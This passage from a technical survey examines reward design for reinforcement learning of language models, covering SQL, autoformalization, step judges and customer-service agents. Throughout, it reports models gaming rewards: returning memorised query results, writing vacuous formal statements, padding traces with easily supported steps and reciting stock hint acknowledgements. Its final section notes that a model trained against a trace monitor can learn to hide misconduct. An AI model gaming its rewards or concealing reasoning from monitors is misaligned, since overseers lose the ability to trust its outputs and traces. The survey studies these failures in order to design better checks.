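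| SFT epochs | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| 6 | 33.0 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| 12 | 24.4 | Almost unchanged |

Shi and colleagues conclude that GRPO works best after 8 to 10 epochs of SFT. Earlier checkpoints had not learned enough about the task. By epochs 12 and 14, the model put so much probability on one token at each step that it generated nearly the same skeleton every time, so the 16 samples GRPO compared differed little. The epoch-12 model was also closest to the references before GRPO began, so it may simply have had less room to improve.

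The headline 21.3% improvement is measured from the epoch-10 checkpoint, which was worse than the epoch-8 checkpoint. The best result after GRPO is about 9% better than the best result from SFT alone. GRPO still helped, and averaging over three random seeds makes the result more reliable. The exact window is less certain because the SFT scores fluctuate between checkpoints and the test set is small.

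Both penalties were necessary. Without them, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps and began to write invalid definitions such as "defcheck_door_width", or a single empty function. When the researchers removed the overlap reward instead, the model slowly got worse.

Similarity to the reference is an imperfect measure of whether a skeleton is correct. In one example, the model named a function "CheckRuleWidth" where the reference had "GetLinkwayWidth". Shi and colleagues judge that the two serve the same purpose, but an exact comparison of names gives no credit for this. The reward also cannot detect some serious errors, because the skeleton leaves out function bodies. For example, one regulation limits the distance from any point in a flat to its entrance door to 20 metres, and that limit would normally appear in a function body. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded structure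 rather than working code, and suggest running the finished programs on test buildings.

Chen and Wang (2025), in *UML-CoT*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to plan how to clean a messy room shown in a photograph, using diagrams as the intermediate representation. The model first writes a diagram of the objects in the room, then one of the cleaning steps, both in a text form of UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation from software engineering. The reward is one point for the right tags plus a score for how closely the plan matches a reference plan. A small language model measures the similarity of the steps, so the reward is not purely rule-based.

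With GRPO alone, the model never produced a valid diagram, so every output had an accuracy reward of zero. SFT taught the model the notation, but its test scores levelled off after about five epochs. GRPO from the epoch-5 checkpoint raised the scores further, and Chen and Wang attribute this gain to the reward because longer SFT had not helped.

The comparison does not fully support that explanation. SFT used 1,000 annotated images, while the last stage of GRPO added 2,000 new ones, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. An additional GRPO stage on the original 1,000 images is a better test. It raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and superfluous steps, only from 0.580 to 0.590. Chen and Wang also call the share of reference steps that a plan covers its "success rate", but no robot carried out the plans. They scored only the second diagram, so they provide no evidence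 that GRPO made the first one, which contains the model's reasoning, more accurate.

### Queries that return the right rows by luck

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives a real case of the Paris problem. Asked how many different customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, the paper's model wrote a query that counted orders instead of customers. In the database used for the reward, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In another version of the database, 12 customers had placed 15 orders, and the same query gave the wrong answer.

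Buggy queries return the right result most often when the question concerns only a few rows. In databases with 50 customers, 29.2% of realistic buggy queries returned the right result, compared with 0.8% in databases with 500 customers.

The remedy that Rai and colleagues tested is to run each query on hidden copies of the database, each with a small change to the relevant rows. Some changes alter the correct answer, which defeats a query that just returns a number the model saw while exploring the data. Others leave the answer alone but add rows that expose a particular bug, such as cancelled orders that the query should ignore. In the strict version, the reward is

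$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

where *C_k* is 1 if the model's query and the reference query give the same result on database *k*, and 0 otherwise. Database 0 is the original, so one mismatch anywhere reduces the reward to zero.

Before training, they measured how often this reward made mistakes on 1,814 queries with realistic bugs, 2,847 correct queries, and 2,839 deliberate hacks, such as a query that returns a memorised number.

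| Databases used | Buggy queries with full reward | Hacks with full reward | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original and hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

The copies stopped nearly all the hacks but only slightly more than 40% of the bugs that had got through, mostly because a randomly chosen copy often had no row that exposed the bug. Copies chosen with knowledge of the bugs let only 1.5% through, but nobody can list every bug in advance. A single larger database caught more accidental errors than the random copies did, letting 7.8% of buggy queries pass. However, it gave full reward to every query that returned a memorised answer or listed particular customers by number, so a larger database can't replace a hidden one.

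Training with the better reward did not clearly produce a better model. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model and then ran GRPO with each reward, using three random seeds. For training, they softened the new reward to give partial credit according to the share of copies on which the query was right. On their own test set, a query had to be correct on five databases. Spider is an established public benchmark.

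| Training | Own test set | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.4% | 29.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO with one database | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with hidden copies | 8.4% | 29.3% |

Both differences were reversed in one of the three seeds, so neither reward is reliably better. This is probably because the two rewards seldom differed. During training, 84–88% of the model's queries were right on the original database, and only 5–8% of those were right by luck. On the test set, the success rate was only about 10%, which suggests that the training questions were too easy for the model to learn much from them.

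Rai and colleagues did try a harder set of 36 questions on which 89% of the fine-tuned model's successes were lucky. The strict reward should have had a large advantage here, but the model trained with it scored 6.3% on their own test set, compared with 7.1% for the one-database reward. This was a single run on very few questions, so it is weak evidence against hidden copies. Together, the experiments show that a reward can be much harder to cheat without visibly changing the outcome of a short training run.

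The way code compares two results can also let errors through. According to *DualSQL* (2026), the usual method turns each result into a set, which discards duplicate rows and row order, so some wrong queries pass. The paper also notes that a correct query can fail because its columns are in a different order. In the audit by Rai and colleagues, comparing sets on the original database raised the share of buggy queries that received full reward from 29.5% to 37.5%.

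Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for execution rewards. They also found that the reference queries were often wrong. Experts checked 2,500 training examples from the popular BIRD dataset and corrected errors in 61% of them, including the reference query in 52%. A hidden copy cannot help if the reference leaves out the city, because the reward then favours queries with the same omission.

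Reinforcement learning on the corrected examples gave 11–16% higher accuracy than reinforcement learning on the original BIRD training data. Zhu and colleagues then added a program that checks whether two queries are equivalent and a reward for using background facts supplied with the question. With both additions, Kimi-K2.6 reached 93.8% on a corrected test set, slightly above the human benchmark of 92.96%. The additions closed a remaining gap of only 3–4%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from correcting the examples.

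An equivalence checker is a stricter test than extra databases because it looks for any possible data on which two queries differ. Looking for warning signs in the database itself takes less computation. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports that such signals detect 45–60% of errors in meaning in about 30 milliseconds per query. It also reports that, in simulations of GRPO rather than actual language model training, a reward based on these signals removed errors that an execution reward missed.

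### Formal statements that compile with the wrong meaning

Autoformalization translates ordinary mathematical or technical prose into a formal language such as Lean. The compiler checks that the formal statement is well formed and that its types match. It does not have the original text, so it cannot check whether the statement means the same thing.

Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, give an extreme example of a formal statement that compiles but does not express the source problem. The problem concerns the number of regions that *n* great circles create on a sphere, which is *n*² − *n* + 2. The model's formal statement leaves out the circles and the sphere and states only that *n*² − *n* + 2 = *n*² − *n* + 2 for every positive *n*, which is trivially true. In a less obvious case, the source says that certain numbers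 come arbitrarily close to any positive number *x*, but the formal statement requires only that one of them lies between half of *x* and twice *x*.

As with the missing city condition, compilation cannot reveal what the model left out. It is a weaker check than execution, which at least runs the model's output on some data. A prover would not catch the omission later either, because a statement that has lost its content is often easier to prove.

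Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs of informal and formal statements, then ran GRPO on about 16,000 problems. Statements that did not compile received a reward of zero, and a learned judge scored the rest on how well their meaning matched a reference. The table gives results on 495 problems from China's university entrance examination, where the same judge decided whether the meaning was correct. The last column is derived from the other two.

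| Training | Compiles | Compiles with the right meaning | Right meaning among those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 10.2% | 51% |
| GRPO only | 50.9% | 28.1% | 55% |
| SFT | 61.8% | 41.0% | 66% |
| SFT, then GRPO on the same problems | 62.9% | 40.6% | 65% |
| SFT, then GRPO on new problems | 77.6% | 51.4% | 66% |

Training with GRPO on new problems raised the share of statements with the right meaning by about 10 percentage points. But among the statements that compiled, that share did not change, and the same was true on a harder set of university competition problems. GRPO mainly taught the model to write statements that compile, even though its reward also measured meaning. However, statements that compile only after GRPO may come from harder problems, in which case a constant share could hide some improvement. Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, a specialised model trained elsewhere,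 had the highest compile rate, at 84.2%, but only 44.6% of its statements had the right meaning.

If a trusted formal version exists, a prover can try to derive it and the model's statement from each other. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) reports that the reward and the success rate on this two-way test rose together during reinforcement learning. The test has the opposite weakness to execution, since it often rejects correct statements. Su and colleagues note that this happens because the prover cannot find a proof when two equivalent statements look very different.

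*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to run formal statements. Its models write specifications in Lean that define a program's valid inputs and correct outputs. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Lean often cannot run such a definition directly, so the model also writes an executable version. Code then tests whether this version accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. If the model omits the requirement that the items be the same, the specification accepts 1, 2, 9 as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2, and a test with that output exposes the omission. An empty statement like the one about great circles would accept every output, so it would fail every test that uses a wrong one.

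The reward depends on the first stage that an output fails. An output that does not compile gets 0.1, one that compiles but fails a test gets 0.2, and one that passes every stage gets 1. The intermediate values mattered because the models rarely succeeded at first. In 37–47% of groups no specification passed every stage, but the rewards still differed within more than 86% of those groups. The reward is zero if the model hard-codes answers to the tests. The later stages use learned models to judge meaning, so the reward is only partly rule-based. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

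| Model and training | AuXSpec's own test | Verina |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, none | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| SFT | 10.1% | 37.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 87.0% |
| 27 billion parameters, none | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| SFT | 18.7% | 57.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 91.9% |

The results on Verina, a separate benchmark with expert-written specifications, are more convincing than those on AuXSpec's own test, which uses the same kinds of check as the reward. Reinforcement learning did more than make the models choose their best existing answers more often. After reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 88.2% of AuXSpec's test with 8 attempts per problem, while the SFT version solved 85.7% with 256. However, reinforcement learning also used 8,579 problems that SFT had not, and SFT was still improving as the researchers added data. The comparison therefore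 overstates the effect of the method alone, though the extra data probably does not account for gains this large.

The tests run only the executable version, which could differ from the formal definition it is meant to match. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. In their 3,037 training and test problems, these proof attempts exposed 31 errors that every test and judge had missed. After reinforcement learning, the proof succeeded for 99.2% of the specifications that the checks had accepted.

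Even this proof cannot show that the specification matches the problem, because both versions can contain the same misunderstanding. Two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90 as correct. All the errors were in the definition of a valid input, which the proof assumes is correct.

### When supervised fine-tuning is enough

SFT is most likely to be enough when there are many correct examples and little choice in how to write the output. *AuXSpec* had about 19,500 checked examples, but a specification can be written in many ways, and one wrong condition makes the whole specification wrong. SFT alone solved less than a fifth of the problems on the paper's own test.

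Translating single sentences into logic leaves less room for choice. In *A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF*, Jiang and Zhu (2025) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this task and scored it by logical equivalence to a reference. SFT reached 85.0, and a version of GRPO that also trains on the reference reached 87.4. This 2.4-point gain may not justify the extra resources, especially since the reward and the test used the same measure.

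SFT is not an option when nobody has written the examples. *FormaRL* (2025) reports successful reinforcement learning for autoformalization with 859 informal statements and no formal translations. The SFT methods it cites for comparison needed between 25,200 and 243,000 labelled examples.

Citations in dialogue seem to be a clear case where SFT is enough. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six models to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages and to cite the passage behind each claim. After SFT, five of the six scored 0.980 out of 1 for citing the right passages in English. GRPO, using a reward that combined citation rules with a learned check of factual consistency, then changed the main overall scores by at most 0.008.

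Pandya suggests four possible reasons: the scores were already near their limit, the KL penalty held the model too close to its starting point, the citation reward was too coarse, and 500 steps with groups of four were too few. The first reason fits the English results for every model except LLaMA-3.2-1B, which never cited anything in English after SFT. GRPO did not change that, presumably because none of the model's sampled answers contained a citation to reinforce. The first reason also doesn't fit Mistral-7B's Hindi citations, which scored only 0.522 after SFT and 0.531 after GRPO. The experiment supports stopping after SFT for the models that had learned the task, but it is a poor test of what GRPO could do for the others.

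The score of 0.980 is also less impressive because Flan-T5-Base, the smallest of the six models, scored 0.960 in English before any training, when its replies had little in common with the reference answers. To test whether citations depended on their sources, Pandya removed the cited passage and measured the share of citations that disappeared. For Flan-T5-Base, this share rose from 65% before training to 89% after SFT. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 77% to zero, so the model kept citing passages after they were removed. SFT had taught Mistral-7B where to place citations, but neither the citation score nor the GRPO stage revealed that those citations no longer depended on their sources.

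## What rule-based rewards miss and what learned judges add

A rule can match a citation to a passage number, but it cannot compare the meaning of a sentence with that of a passage. A learned judge can, and researchers have used judges to reward steps that a source supports and that help answer the question. But judges make mistakes, and a model in training can exploit whatever a judge fails to measure.

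### Where fixed rules run out

A deterministic check covers only the claims its designer listed. Kim and colleagues' chess reward scored seven kinds of claim, so a false remark about anything else, such as pawn structure, did not lower the model's reward. Most checks also need something to compare the output with, such as a chess engine, a solver or a reference query. Usually nothing like that exists for a summary of a contract or a reply to a complaint. If the reference is wrong, the check rewards outputs that match the mistake.

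Models can also meet a rule's conditions without doing what the rule was meant to reward, as they did with one-command Lean proofs, database queries that were right by luck, and chess analyses that repeated the same move.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated form of the hint test as a training reward. When a hint changed the model's answer, a program searched the output for words that acknowledged the hint. After Qwen3-14B was trained on this reward with GRPO, its average pass rate on the hint test across four reasoning benchmarks rose from 66% to 78%, while its accuracy fell from 51% to 46%. Some of the rise may reflect real disclosure, but a stock phrase about the hint would earn the same reward. The researchers used this model only to show how high the score could go.

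Even a check that caught every false step could not show that the written steps caused the model's answer, and neither could a learned judge that reads the same finished text.

### Checking steps against a source text

Many reasoning traces draw on a document, and their errors are often errors of meaning. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) includes two examples that no parser would catch. In one, the source attributes ethical dilemmas to "almost all" advances in genetic research, and the model's step extends this to every advance. In the other, the model's output includes the false claim that the references do not give the date of a building.

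*GRACE* is a benchmark for judges of reasoning steps. A step passes if each of its claims appears in the source or follows from it, whether or not the claims are true. One model worked out which city a football club belonged to by relying on the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The step failed because none of the supplied passages mentioned that fact. Pham and colleagues also distinguish this kind of support from whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

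Three language models labelled the steps of about 160,000 traces. Pham and colleagues built a training set of 6,915 traces on which these labels mostly agreed. They chose 437 traces with conflicting labels for the test set, and people labelled all 2,044 steps in those traces. Of the test traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. That rate may not hold for ordinary traces, because the researchers chose difficult cases.

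The best judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had an F1 score of 81 out of 100 for identifying unsupported steps. Training on *GRACE* raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50 to 71. Judges also did better with a list of the errors to look for. Without the list, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77 to 69. A learned judge therefore still depends on a designer to name the likely mistakes, although it can recognise them in wording nobody anticipated.

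Pham and colleagues then used a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model, which had scored 69 on the test set, as the judge in GRPO. The reward was the share of steps the judge accepted plus a score for word overlap with the reference answer, with a penalty for bad formatting. The two middle columns give answer scores out of 100.

| Model and training | Logic questions | Questions across several documents | Steps judged supported |
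|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% |
| Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% |
| Answer and step rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% |
| Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% |
| Answer and step rewards | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% |

For the smallest model, rewarding only the answer made the steps worse, while adding the judge made them better than they were at the start. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the final share of supported steps was less than one point above its starting value. The step reward also improved the answers. During training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the answer score levelled off at 0.62–0.64 with the answer reward alone and reached 0.65–0.66 with both rewards.

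Qwen3.5-27B, which produced the scores in the last column, was also one of the three models whose labels were used to train the reward judge. A second evaluator gave similar results, but it came from the same family as another of the labellers. If these models miss the same errors, the training could have exploited that without lowering the score. The reward also increases with the share of supported steps, which encourages padding the output with unnecessary steps that are easy to support.

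### Two methods named FaithRL

Two research groups independently named their methods FaithRL, and both methods judge each sentence of a trace. Nie, Deng and colleagues describe theirs in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, and Gui, Li and colleagues in *FaithRL*. Both methods train models to answer questions from supplied documents, but they use the judge differently.

| | Nie and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
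|---|---|---|
| Judge | HHEM-2.1, a model for detecting unsupported claims | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Each sentence must match | The source text | The facts needed for the answer |
| If the answer is right | Supported sentences earn +1 and others −1 | Only supported sentences are reinforced |
| If the answer is wrong | Every sentence earns −1 | Only unsupported sentences are penalised |
| GPU time compared with GRPO | From 18% less to 40% more | 14% more |

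Nie and colleagues show that a false step can reflect a misunderstanding that affects a model's answers to other questions, even when the original answer was right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps and, from each set of five, kept the one the model failed most often. The two models tested gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of these questions. Keeping only the hardest question in each set inflates these rates.

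Rewarding every supported sentence also led to the true but uninformative sentences mentioned earlier. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, one model kept repeating who had directed which film. It gave both men's dates of birth but never compared the dates.

In reply, Nie and colleagues added a penalty for repetition of meaning. For each sentence, a second model finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the judge has accepted the new sentence, its reward becomes

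$$R = \max(0,\ 1 - 0.2L)$$

where *L* is the number of sentences so far, including this one, that have repeated the same earlier sentence. The first repeat earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words. The penalty for repeated meaning had a modest effect. Without it, average answer accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 62.3% to 61.1%, and the share of answers that the source supported fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. It also misses irrelevant sentences that are new, such as a fact about another film by the same director.

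Most of the gain in supported answers came from resampling rather than from the step rewards. When the judge finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two outputs that are identical up to the error. With the step rewards alone, accuracy rose, but the share of answers supported by the source increased only from 66.2% to 67.2%.

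People checked the judge on 200 responses and found a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. After training, Nie and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, to measure the traces, which makes their result more convincing. In outputs with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3% to 5.4% in Qwen3-1.7B. Training time fell in some runs, even with the added computation of running the judge, because the outputs became much shorter. Qwen3-1.7B's outputs averaged 231 tokens, compared with 1,805 under ordinary GRPO.

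Gui and colleagues avoid the incentive to pad by using their judge only to select which sentences the update affects. Its verdicts aren't part of the reward, so a trace doesn't score higher for containing more supported sentences. The judge compares each sentence with the facts needed for the answer, so it also rejects true but irrelevant statements. This method requires those facts for every training question. Gui and colleagues took them from a dataset that breaks each question into simpler ones with known answers.

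Some of their questions had no answer in the documents, and the right response was to decline. The reward for the whole output depends on how often the starting model was right (*x*₀) and how often it gave a wrong answer (*y*₀):

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, or declining an unanswerable question | *y*₀ |
| Declining an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*x*₀ |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of one test set correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. With these rates, attempting an answerable question has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. With an ordinary outcome reward of 1 or 0, guessing always has the higher expected reward.

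Gui and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is what remains after the other two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| With the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% | 11.4% |
| With the sentence judge | 77.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

Each part reduced accuracy when used alone, but combining them left it almost unchanged. The full method halved the number of wrong answers, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. This is useful where wrong answers do harm, but it is not evidence that the model could solve more problems.

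The large rise in supported steps reported earlier for this method was measured with the same judge used in training, so part of it could come from the model learning what that judge accepts. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which the training didn't include, 74.1% of steps passed, compared with 67.5% after GRPO. There the judge compared the steps with one reference solution, so it might have rejected valid alternatives. The 14% increase in GPU time is relative to a version of GRPO that already used the 70-billion-parameter model to grade answers, so the increase would be larger for a project that checks answers with rules.

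### Support and completeness in customer service

A model that states only what it can support may leave out what the reader needs. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* while training an agent that looks up customer records and rules before answering questions about a bank's referral scheme. They judged claims in the agent's reply rather than in a trace, but rewarding a trace involves the same trade-off between support and completeness.

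They had thousands of past replies from human operators, which look like ideal examples for supervised fine-tuning. An automated check against the agent's knowledge base and tools, however, found full support for only 74.8% of the claims in these replies. Operators could consult records that the agent could not, so an agent trained to copy them would learn to state facts that it had no way of knowing. (The check flagged too much: on a sample of 100, only 66% of the gaps it reported were real, though it found 90% of the real ones.)

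Stoianov and colleagues instead used the supported claims as a list of points to cover. One judge score, precision *p*, measures how much of the agent's reply has support in what the agent looked up. Another, coverage *c*, measures how many of the operator's supported claims the reply includes. A common way to combine two such scores is their harmonic mean, F1. But F1 treats a fully supported reply that covers half the points exactly like a complete reply with half its claims unsupported, and gives both 0.67. The final reward was built around

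$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

which gives these replies 0.65 and 0.50. It also gives a supported reply some credit even if it covers none of the operator's points.

The table shows results on 500 conversations. "Flagged" is the share of text replies in which a GPT-5.5 judge found an unsupported or distorted claim or a broken service rule. The agent could also ask a question, leave the referral service or hand the customer to a person.

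| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Flagged | Met the customer's need | Replied in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| SFT on GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| GRPO, precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| GRPO, coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.5, the teacher for SFT, had 15.8% of its replies flagged when it checked its drafts. The final GRPO agent and an agent trained with SFT and then GRPO (9.4%) both made fewer such errors than this teacher. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the lower error rates, since the simpler rewards gave much worse results than SFT.

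The improvement came from a series of narrower rewards. Under F1, the agent nearly stopped searching its knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. A small bonus for retrieving the right sections reduced the share of flagged replies from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the bonus raised it to 30.7%. Adding a judge for service rules lowered the share to 17.2%, and replacing F1 with the final formula lowered it to 12.3%. Professional assessors then reviewed 674 replies, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into ten specific checks, such as whether the reply confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. These checks lowered the share to 8.1%, and it was 8.6% after penalties for long or malformed outputs were added. Some of the gain arose because training penalised the same broken service rules that the evaluation counted.

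The GRPO agent also replied far more often than the SFT agent. Flagged replies occurred in a similar share of all conversations, 7.6% for GRPO and 8.2% for SFT. The GRPO agent met the customer's need less often. GRPO improved how well the agent's replies were supported more than it improved their relevance.

Human assessors confirmed the difference in support, finding unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of SFT replies and 0.6% of GRPO replies in the same 800 live conversations per agent. Absolute error rates depend heavily on the judge. In the offline test, GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the GRPO agent's replies and Kimi K3 flagged 1.5%, but all four judges tested ranked GRPO ahead of SFT. Compared with human assessments of 1,025 replies, the GPT-5.5 judge had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74%. Many of the disagreements came from different grading criteria or from currency symbols that the annotation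 software had corrupted.

Another GRPO agent shows what can happen when a judge measures the wrong quality. Its reward replaced coverage with a mix of how closely a reply followed the structure of a good operator's answer and whether it met the customer's need. A judge of structure and presentation preferred this agent's replies to the final agent's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. But GPT-5.5 flagged 23.5% of this agent's replies, a higher share than it flagged for the SFT teacher. In a live trial, 78.6% of the agent's conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent. The researchers had calibrated the structure judge against people's preferences, but a judge can measure a quality accurately even when it is the wrong quality to reward.

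### Traces that other models can follow

A trace can also be tested by giving part of it to another reader. In a method called REMuL, Sivakumaran and colleagues cut a model's trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and passed each part to three other models, called listeners. Each listener continued the reasoning to an answer without seeing the original one. The reward was the number of listener answers that matched the first model's answer, from 0 to 9:

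$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

where *a* is the original answer and *a_ij* is listener *i*'s answer after the *j*th cut.

This check is learned because it relies on the listeners' ability to reason, but they don't have to judge individual steps. It mainly measures whether the trace leads listeners to its answer. As with Yu and colleagues' sufficiency score, a trace with a false step can get full marks if the listeners accept the step. The listeners also see the question, so they may agree on an easy problem whatever the trace contains.

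The reward for agreement made Qwen3-14B less accurate. Sivakumaran and colleagues added credit for right answers to it, but that didn't help. They then left the reward unchanged and followed GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone, with no loss on the trace. The figures are averages across the four benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint.

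| Training | Accuracy | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Reward for listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Listener agreement, then SFT on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Separating the two goals worked much better than adding them together. The final method raised accuracy by nearly two points and kept most of the improvement in disclosure. But the effects are modest, and one benchmark had only 120 questions. Disclosure was also measured with the word search, though here the model was not directly rewarded for using the right words.

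By one score based on cutting the trace short, rewarding listener agreement made answers depend on more of the reasoning, with gains of up to 4.6 points. The traces also became shorter and more direct. The reward could in principle have reduced causal use, because the easiest way to bring nine continuations to the same answer is to state it in the first quarter of the trace, which would make the rest unnecessary. The extra computation is all in training, where every output needs nine further continuations, because only the original model is needed afterwards.

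### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A further option uses a reference answer but neither a rule nor a judge. The model writes a trace *z* for question *x*, and the program appends the reference answer *a*\* and reads off the probability that the model gives it. The reward is

$$r(z) = p(a^* \mid x, z)$$

or, for a long answer, the average log-probability of its tokens. The reference can be ordinary prose that no parser could compare with the model's own answer. The method is also cheap, since the model only has to process the reference text rather than generate anything new.

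Suppose the model writes four traces for the candle problem, and the reference answer is 8. The probabilities here are invented.

| Trace | Probability of 8 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.95 | +0.84 |
| 1 − 5 = 4 hours; 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.95 | +0.84 |
| 5 − 1 = 4 hours | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 5 + 1 = 6 hours; 6 × 2 = 12 | 0.02 | −1.60 |

The unfinished trace gets partial credit without any step labels. But the method reinforces the false subtraction as strongly as the true one, which is the central weakness of an outcome reward.

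It differs from supervised fine-tuning in what it teaches about the trace. If the aim is to raise the average log-probability of the reference answer, the update has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(a^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first part makes traces that lead to the reference answer more likely relative to other traces. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's trace does not include this comparison. The second part is supervised fine-tuning on the answer, given a trace that the model wrote. The last stage of REMuL has the same form, and it raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 53.0% with no training loss applied to the trace.

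The formula has two problems. Most tokens in a long reference answer are routine wording, so a trace that helps the model predict the author's style can score well even if it misses the decisive fact. And if the model already knows the answer, the trace hardly changes the answer's probability, but GRPO magnifies the small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group with probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, the last trace gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had led to the only wrong answer of the four. Skipping groups with very small differences can reduce this second problem. Subtracting the probability of the answer without a trace would not help, because that value is the same for the whole group and cancels out.

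### Judging text that people rely on for oversight

People who supervise a model may read its traces for signs of misconduct, and rewarding the trace changes what they read. Training against a monitor of the trace can teach a model to hide whatever the monitor penalises. Rewarding a model for acknowledging hints carries a related risk, because the model may learn to recite the acknowledgement whether or not it used the hint.

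Developers can keep some tests out of the reward, as Nie and colleagues did when they measured their traces with a second judge. They can also try to preserve disclosure without scoring it, as Jia and colleagues did by changing which tokens contributed to the update.
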